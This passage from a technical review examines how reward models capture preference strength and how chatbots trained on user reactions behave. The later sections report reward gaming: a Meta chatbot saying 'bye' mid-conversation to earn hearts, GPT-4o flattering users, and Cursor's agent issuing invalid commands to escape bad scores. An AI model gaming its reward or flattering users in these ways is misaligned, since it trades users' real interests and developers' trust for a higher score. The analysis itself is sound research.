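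An acceptability classifier can't separate ties from splits in this way because it has only two labels, so the probability of "good" determines the whole distribution.

Much of the disagreement seems to reflect taste. In the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, the length of the outputs played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the outputs played a part in 14% and 24%. Asking the same people twice would show how firm their preferences are. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a formula for this:

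D_diff − D_same = τ/2

D_diff is the chance that two different people choose differently, and D_same is the chance that one person asked twice gives different answers. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, τ is the variance of people's average answers. Suppose 70% of all choices favor A, which makes D_diff 0.42. If each person picks A 70% of the time, D_same is also 0.42 and τ is 0. If 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, D_same is 0 and τ is 0.84.

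### Willingness to pay

People can all prefer the same output even when the difference is trivial, so Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments of how much an improvement is worth. Five labelers ranked pairs of outputs and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In one example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the labeler would pay up to 6.34 for the better one. In another, both outputs explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the labeler would pay up to 0.13 for the more informative one. The labelers estimated that entering an amount made each judgment take 6% to 10% longer.

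The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were broadly similar. They also put each labeler's amounts on a common scale, so it wouldn't matter if a labeler overstated every amount by the same factor. Labelers expressed some of the judgments as multiples of a reference improvement rather than in money. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data, and in a separate check, labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

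Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on the choices alone, using DPO, and another on the payments, using a squared-error version of DPO. They then compared the gaps between each model's implicit scores with the payments for new pairs. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error, and they conclude from this that Bradley-Terry scores predict preference strength poorly.

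This result depends on the units. Bradley-Terry gaps are in log-odds, and one unit of log-odds need not equal one unit of payment. If a model's gaps were exactly three times the payments, they would capture relative strength perfectly, but their squared error would be four times that of a model that gave every pair a gap of zero. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments for training so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley-Terry gaps, but they don't mention any rescaling in the error comparison.

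Matching the standard deviations wouldn't fully solve the problem. Training on payments to minimize squared error makes a model give small gaps when it can't predict the payments well, and training on choices doesn't have this effect. If neither model had learned anything about the payments, the payment-trained model would give gaps near zero, and the choice-trained model would give gaps that vary as much as the payments do but are unrelated to them. The payment-trained model's mean squared error would still be 50% lower.

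The two models may have learned little. In a later experiment with the same data, training on payments led to the preferred output in 51.6% of held-out cases and training on choices in 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with higher payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the model trained on payments did learn something about which pairs mattered. The correlation between gaps and payments would have been a better test than the squared error, because it doesn't depend on units.

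Another of their experiments avoids comparing units. They set up pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. In 401 cases, the payments for the three prompts identified a preferred model 90.3% of the time and the choices 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the payments got 91.7% right and the choices 33.3%. (Both methods count as right if the labeler liked the models equally.)

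This supports the claim that payments contain information that single choices lack. But the labelers may have tried to make their overall verdicts fit the payments they had entered. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results. The experiment doesn't show how well score gaps from a reward model trained on many choices would have done.

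They also object that payments should follow a logistic distribution under the Bradley-Terry model, whereas the actual payments were more concentrated around the middle. This objection seems mistaken, because the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in a single comparison and doesn't restrict how preference strengths vary from pair to pair.

### A measure that ignores units

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of how well a model has learned preference strength, the Pearson distance correlation (PDC). For randomly drawn pairs of outputs, it is the correlation between the absolute size of the true differences and the absolute size of the predicted ones:

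PDC = Corr(|u(A) − u(B)|, |û(A) − û(B)|)

Here u is the true utility and û is the model's score. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances.

The four outputs from the previous section have acceptance rates of 95% for A, 80% for B, 65% for D and 50% for C. This example assumes that the log-odds of these rates are the true utilities. One model uses the acceptance probabilities as scores. A lopsided model scores A at 3.0, B at 2.8, D at 2.6 and C at 0.

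| Pair | True difference | Probability model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| A and D | 2.33 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 2.94 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| B and D | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 1.39 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| D and C | 0.62 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| PDC | 1 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

Both models put all four outputs in the right order, so they have the same accuracy. Multiplying a model's scores by ten wouldn't change its PDC. Reversing the order of the scores wouldn't change it either, so a model that is always wrong about which output is better can have a PDC of 1. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend using PDC together with accuracy.

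A model can also have a high PDC and still make sizable errors. The probability model scores 0.87, although it gives A and B the same gap as B and D when one true difference is twice the other. The main obstacle to measuring PDC on real outputs is that nobody knows their true utilities. Researchers could use payments or average ratings instead, but noise in these would lower the correlation even for a perfect model.

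### Response times and agreement as training signals

Kaufmann and colleagues use the PDC to test ResponseRank, their method for learning from indirect signs of preference strength, such as response times. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps, using only the order of the times.

An imaginary comparison with a gap of zero goes at the end of each ranking, which pushes the model to score the chosen output above the rejected one. With two comparisons, a gap of s₁ for the faster choice and s₂ for the slower one, the model's probability of the observed ranking is

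[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] · [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

The model is trained to maximize this probability. If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.42, and swapping the two gaps lowers it to 0.17. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(s), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. It also had a higher PDC. Performance fell clearly when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so the gains came from the information in the times. The simulated annotators were designed to answer faster when their preferences were stronger.

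On MultiPref, the method did poorly with real response times, perhaps because annotators spent part of that time stating the strength of their preference, judging separate qualities and writing explanations. It worked better with agreement among the four annotators, which raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. With agreement, the method could also match the Bradley-Terry model's score using about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own statements of strength raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

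These language experiments measured how often the models ranked outputs correctly, so they don't show whether the gaps matched the strength of people's preferences. Part of the gain on MultiPref's own test pairs didn't come from information about strength, because even random rankings of the comparisons beat the main Bradley-Terry model there. Kaufmann and colleagues think this happened because the ranking loss limits overfitting. Random rankings gave no such benefit on RewardBench 2.

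### Stated strength

Some reward models learn from grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", and researchers can test whether their score gaps predict the grades of new pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues did this with 448 pairs from HelpSteer2, graded on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. They compared their method, which learns scores and thresholds together, with three Bradley-Terry variants that account for preference strength. One variant gives strong preferences more weight, another sets a larger target gap for them, and the third treats each grade as a probability of winning. For these variants, they kept the trained scores fixed and fitted only the thresholds.

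| Training method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on strong preferences | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Larger target for strong preferences | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Grades as probabilities | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Scores and thresholds together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

Learning the thresholds together with the scores clearly helped. But the other three variants did so poorly that their results suggest a problem with fitting thresholds afterward. According to Wang and colleagues, who collected the grades, about 22% of pairs had an overall grade of 0 and another 33% had a slight preference. If the test pairs are similar, a program that always predicted "no preference" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time, which is better than all three variants. The models may have fitted their training pairs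 so closely that thresholds suited to those pairs didn't work on new ones. The table therefore isn't good evidence that ordinary Bradley-Terry gaps contain no information about stated strength.

Even the best method predicted the exact grade in only 30% of pairs. On validation data, it predicted about 55% of grades exactly and 85% within one grade. Predicting one person's grade would be harder, because these grades are a cleaned consensus.

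Afsharrad and colleagues compared the sizes of mistakes on RewardBench. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, the average score gap was 3.8, compared with 0.5 for their own model. They conclude that their model's mistakes are much less severe. But the two models' scores have different units, and a penalty on large thresholds keeps the scale of their model small. Dividing each average by the model's typical gap on correctly ranked pairs would make the comparison fairer. Their model also made 35% fewer mistakes, which doesn't depend on units.

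Another of their experiments shows that benchmark accuracy depends little on preference strength. They moved the training grades up or down by one step, for every pair in some runs. The average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades.

*TrustRoboReward* (2026) provides a rare test of whether reward models for robots measure preference strength better by judging outputs separately or in pairs. It compares several models' judgments with people's fine-grained preference ratings on 1,000 test cases. The best model's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.42 when it scored items separately and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. Every other model tested also did better with pairs. This fits the evidence that people apply somewhat different standards to single items and to pairs. But these results compare two ways for a model to give its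 judgment, so they don't show what would happen if the training data were yes/no labels.

A more direct approach is to ask people which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes training on such judgments, even when the two preferences concern outputs for different prompts. Training then uses the score gap for the weaker preference as a minimum for the stronger one's gap. The same judgments could also be used to test whether a reward model gives the stronger preference the larger gap. This test would not require assuming that "much better" is, say, three times as strong as "slightly better".

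### Gaps that researchers call preference strength

Some researchers use a reward model's own score gaps as the measure of preference strength. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, with the data in a different order each time. They defined the preference strength of a pair as the average score gap between the chosen and rejected outputs across the ten models. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models tended to score the rejected output higher.

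As a check on this measure, GPT-4 judged new pairs sorted by their average gap. It agreed with the original label 95.6% of the time for the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of the time for pairs with gaps near zero, and only 16.4% of the time for the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps. In that last group, GPT-4 mostly agreed with the reward models rather than the annotators.

GPT-4's agreement with the reward models is good evidence that when the gap is large, the output with the higher score is usually better. Large gaps are therefore useful for finding wrong labels. After the labels on the pairs with the lowest gaps were flipped, reward models learned more from those pairs. The agreement is weaker evidence about strength than the payments or grades, because GPT-4 only judged which output was better, not whether the improvement was trivial or important. GPT-4 and the reward models may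 also share biases, for example toward longer outputs, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate about people.

The test also can't check the size of the largest gaps. In one example, a refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored an average of 9.2 higher than an output that gave an address. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap implies that people would choose the refusal 99.99% of the time. A group of 500 pairs is too small to distinguish 99.99% from 99.5%, even though those rates correspond to gaps of 9.2 and 5.3.

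The researchers then trained a new reward model with these gaps as targets, so that pairs with large gaps would get even larger ones. This can improve accuracy, but it adds no information from people about how strong a preference is. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) also uses predicted differences to weight training examples. Its evidence is similar, in that predictions were more often correct when the predicted difference was larger.

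### Tests of absolute labels

Most of these studies trained their reward models on comparisons. Only the rating models of Zhang and colleagues were both trained on absolute judgments of chatbot outputs and had their score gaps checked against human agreement. Those judgments were five-step ratings rather than good/bad labels. Han and colleagues trained on single yes/no labels, but they made these labels from comparisons and tested only the order of the scores.

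Research on toxic comments comes closer to testing people's own yes/no labels. *Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022) describes an entry in a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which models predicted which of two comments people would find more harmful. Some of the training data were Wikipedia comments that people had labeled yes or no for six kinds of toxicity. The team added up each comment's labels using weights they chose themselves, from 4 for "toxic" to 12 for "severe toxic".

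The best single model trained on these yes/no labels agreed with people on 80.2% of the test pairs. BERT, an older language model, reached 78.8% when trained on the same labels and 78.4% when trained on scores that other researchers had derived from people's rankings of comments. But the yes/no dataset was about 14 times as large, and both versions of BERT reached only about 61% on a separate set of validation pairs. The results suggest that models trained on yes/no labels can predict which of two texts people prefer about as well as models trained on rankings can.

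Das and colleagues also examined the 100 pairs with the largest score gaps among those where the model disagreed with the annotator. They judged that the annotator was wrong in 68 pairs, the model was wrong in 3, and the two comments were equally toxic in the other 29. In those 29, a very large gap corresponded to no real difference. Because the 100 pairs were selected for their large gaps, they don't show how often this happens overall. Nobody measured how much more toxic one comment was than the other in the remaining pairs.

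Yes/no labels at two different thresholds could reveal more about strength. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both the average and the spread of people's impressions of an output, if the impressions follow a normal curve. Write z₁ and z₂ for the acceptance rates at the lower threshold τ₁ and the higher threshold τ₂, converted into standard deviations. Then

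spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

average = τ₁ + spread · z₁

The daring joke from earlier, which some people adore and others hate, had an average of 2 and a spread of 4. Only 69% of people accepted it, while 84% accepted an output with an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If people also answer a stricter question, with a threshold 2 units higher, 50% accept the joke and 16% accept the other output. For the joke, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so the formulas give a spread of 4 and an average of 2. For the other output, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, which gives a spread of 1 and an average of 1. With both questions, we can tell that the joke is better on average. The distance between the thresholds is the unit, so we can compare strengths across prompts only if that distance means the same thing on every prompt.

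Fang and colleagues report that adding such labels to comparisons improved reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But they made the labels by checking whether an output's score from another reward model or a language-model judge passed each cutoff. A score that passes a cutoff once will pass it every time, so the estimated spread may not reflect how much people disagree.

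No published study appears to have trained a classifier on people's own good/bad labels of chatbot outputs and compared its score gaps with any of these measures of strength. Researchers could run a first test on HelpSteer2, which already has both ratings and stated preference strengths for many pairs. They could count ratings of 4 and 5 as "good" and the rest as "bad", train a classifier on those labels, and check how well its score gaps correlate with the stated strengths. This test would probably overstate how well ordinary user labels work, because the annotators saw both outputs before rating them.

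## Evidence from deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

Companies that run chatbots get yes/no labels from their users every day, and can train on these labels and then measure how users react to the resulting chatbot. Han and colleagues did both at Meta, where users can press and hold an output and choose a heart, which the company calls a "Love" reaction. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

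Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's output. Users had given 100,000 of the outputs a heart, and the rest counted as negative examples.

### Enriched training data

As explained earlier, raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% adds about 4.7 to every log-odds score but leaves the gaps unchanged:

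| | First output | Second output | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chance of a heart | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.69 |
| Classifier's probability | 10.0% | 18.2% | 0.69 |

Subtracting 4.7 from each raw score before converting it into a probability restores the live rates. Without this correction, even the ratio between two probabilities is wrong. The second output is twice as likely as the first to get a heart, but its uncorrected probability is only 1.8 times as high.

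On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, meaning it scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. The two messages usually come from different conversations, so the classifier can do well by recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. Suppose affectionate chats account for 80% of the messages with a heart and 10% of those without. A classifier that recognized these chats but ignored the chatbot's output would also have an area of 0.85, yet it would give every output to the same prompt the same score. The Meta classifier can probably rank outputs to the same prompt better than that, since classifiers trained on comparisons split into single outputs ranked new pairs almost as well as a Bradley-Terry model. But Han and colleagues found the Meta classifier poor at telling factual outputs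 from non-factual ones.

### Averages over thousands of prompts

Han and colleagues also used the classifier to forecast how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. For ten versions, none trained directly to attract hearts, they averaged the classifier's scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in the live heart rate. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the classifier useful for choosing between versions.

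An estimate of the average gap can be accurate even if most estimates of individual gaps are not. Suppose a new version's outputs are slightly more likely to get a heart on every prompt, by 0.1 in log-odds, and the classifier's estimate of each gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier then scores the new version's output higher on only 54% of prompts. Over 10,000 prompts the errors nearly cancel, and the estimate of the average gap is off by only about 0.01.

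The ten versions may also have differed mainly in one way, such as how warm they sounded. A classifier that detected only warmth would then rank the versions correctly without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Predicted and observed hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the heart score. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts:

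| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Predicted rise in hearts | | 18% | 33% |
| Observed rise in hearts | | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% confidence interval | | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Outputs containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

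The predicted rises are the ratios between the average scores. The baseline's average score is 22 times the live rate, so the scores are evidently uncorrected probabilities. Their ratios are slightly off, so the predicted rises are approximate.

Both predictions were too high but within the confidence intervals. A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, too few to distinguish a 10% rise from an 18% rise. The shortfall could be due to chance, or it could be real, because training a chatbot to raise a classifier's score tends to favor outputs that the classifier overrates.

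The rise in hearts is better evidence that the reward model can rank outputs than that it can measure how strongly users prefer one to another. During training, the chatbot produced four outputs per prompt and learned from the one selected, so the result depended largely on which output scored highest.

### More farewells and less help

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The chatbot trained most strongly on hearts said "bye" four times as often as the baseline, sometimes in every turn of a conversation that the user was trying to continue. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

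But farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. If the additional farewells got hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Much of the rest probably came from tone, since the outputs became more cheerful and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The classifier's high scores for farewells are accurate, since farewells do get more hearts. A message that gets hearts at twice the average rate scores 0.69 higher, and reading that gap as a preference would imply that people choose a farewell over an average message 67% of the time. But many people give a heart because they are about to leave, and a chatbot that says goodbye in the middle of a task doesn't make them about to leave. Even when a farewell does cause an extra heart, that doesn't show that the user valued the farewell more than a plain answer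 to a question.

The helpfulness scores, which come from a Bradley-Terry model, fell as the weight on hearts grew. Han and colleagues report declines of 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no fixed meaning because Bradley-Terry scores have no true zero. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. If the gap were that large on every prompt and the Bradley-Terry model were well calibrated, people would choose the baseline's output about 56% of the time.

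Hearts have some connection with value. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share of a new user's first-day outputs that got a heart, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But this compares different users, and people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more. It doesn't show that the output more likely to get a heart is the more valuable one.

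### Silence as a "bad" label

Most people who like an output don't react to it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) studied an earlier Meta chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which had thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Only 31% of users ever pressed either. Crowd workers later judged samples of the chatbot's messages and rated 89.7% of the liked ones as good, along with 82.5% of those without a reaction. If a developer had labeled every message without a reaction "bad", the crowd workers would have disagreed with more than four out of five of those labels.

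Counting silence as "bad" also distorts the gaps, even if everyone is equally likely to react. Suppose people who like an output give it a heart one time in 1,000 and other people never do. Outputs A, B and C, which 95%, 80% and 50% of people accept, then get hearts 0.095%, 0.080% and 0.050% of the time:

| Pair | Gap from good/bad labels | Gap from hearts and silence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.56 | 0.17 |
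| B and C | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 2.94 | 0.64 |

The gap between A and B shrinks to about a ninth of its proper size and becomes smaller than the gap between B and C. When reactions are this rare, the gap in log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the two acceptance rates (0.95/0.80 for A and B). It no longer reflects that people reject B four times as often as A. Correcting for enriched training data doesn't help, because it leaves all gaps unchanged.

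Developers who have both thumbs up and thumbs down can avoid this problem by leaving out the silent cases. Let p be the share of people who like an output, u the chance that someone who likes it presses thumbs up, and d the chance that someone who dislikes it presses thumbs down. Among the reactions,

odds of thumbs up = [p / (1 − p)] · (u / d)

If u/d is the same for two outputs, it cancels from the gap between them, so the gap is correct even if unhappy users react ten times as often as happy ones.

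The ratio isn't always the same, even for two outputs to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer. A classifier trained on these reactions favors long answers over clarifying questions, although users may be happy with both. The paper also describes three other biases. Users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, the balance of positive and negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, and the classifiers give too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

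### Estimating who stayed silent

*Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, warns that users who do some kinds of tasks may be more critical than others. It therefore supplements thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a language model's judgment of whether the chatbot completed the task. Other researchers try to correct the ratings themselves.

The share of satisfied users is hard to infer from reactions because different explanations can fit the same counts. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Perhaps 800 users were satisfied and 5% of them reacted, while 30% of the 200 dissatisfied users did. Or perhaps 400 were satisfied, 600 were dissatisfied, and 10% of each group reacted. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that each topic gives two counts but has three unknowns: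 the share of satisfied users and the reaction rate of each group.

The researchers tested several corrections by simulating reactions to outputs that GPT-4 had rated. Users were satisfied in 62.5% of cases, but only 26% of the reactions were positive because dissatisfied users reacted up to ten times as often. Methods without outside knowledge of the reaction rates missed the true satisfaction rate by at least 22 percentage points. A method given rough values for the reaction rates estimated 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. This was helped by the fact that its typical reaction rate for satisfied users, 7%, was also the average rate in the simulation. A company would have to get such a figure from another source, such as a survey of a random sample of users.

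Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address positive-only signals such as hearts or copying an answer. They treat the chance of a reaction as the product of two probabilities, the chance p that the user likes the output and the chance t that the user would act on liking it. For a silent user,

P(liked the output | silence) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

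When p is 0.8, the probability that a silent user liked the output is 0.78 if people almost never copy this kind of output (t = 0.1), but only 0.29 if they usually copy what they like (t = 0.9). The method estimates p and t for each output, uses them to divide silent cases between "liked" and "disliked", and repeats the process as training continues.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known labels by hiding some of the positive ones. A classifier that counted silence as "bad" explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels, while the reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79%. This strongly suggests that developers shouldn't treat silence as dislike. It is weaker evidence that the method would recover real users' preferences, because the researchers simulated the reactions. When they tested different reaction rates, at least 10% of satisfied users reacted,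 which is probably far more than would with Meta's hearts.

The theory also has a gap. The researchers prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of liking and acting are already correct, but the reactions reveal only the product of the two. A heart rate of 0.1% could come from an output that 90% of people like but rarely react to, or from one that 20% like and react to more often. Swapping the two estimates would fit the reactions equally well.

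### Agreeable outputs

Even if every user reacted, people might reward outputs that they would later regret relying on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Some could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting every message to a romantic partner. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. The share was much lower when users had acted on its advice or drafts, perhaps because users often expressed regret in these conversations.

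These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the ratings don't show that people prefer the riskier of two outputs. In a separate test on artificial prompts, selecting outputs with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had little effect on the rate of risky outputs.

In April 2025, OpenAI had a public failure involving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

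According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small live test seemed to like it. Such tests measured, among other things, thumbs ratings, which had also been used in training. They also included users' side-by-side comparisons, so collecting comparisons doesn't automatically prevent flattery.

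The episode is weak evidence about score gaps in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish the weights on its rewards or say how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. But it illustrates why the size of gaps matters when a developer adds two rewards together. If the main reward is 1.0 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and the thumbs reward is 0.6 higher for the flattering one, the honest answer gets the higher total when the weights are equal. If a change of unit doubled the thumbs gap to 1.2, the flattering answer would get the higher total, even though users' ratings were the same.

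### Later production systems

*CharacterFlywheel* concluded that classifiers of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It used two of them, which predicted a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation, only as additional scores for selecting training examples. It did so partly because the twelfth version of its chatbot had failed. One reward model scored that version's outputs higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, but live users who engaged with it engaged 2.9% less. That reward model had learned from annotators' comparisons, so training too hard on a score can also fail when the score comes from comparisons.

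Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports better results from training directly on user responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that the company can update every five hours. In live tests, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether users keep an edit probably reflects its value better than a heart reaction does, because keeping a bad edit causes them problems.

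The agent still exploited missing labels. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs classifier was instead biased against clarifying questions. In both systems, the scores depended on whether users had a reason or a chance to react, as well as on the quality of the output.
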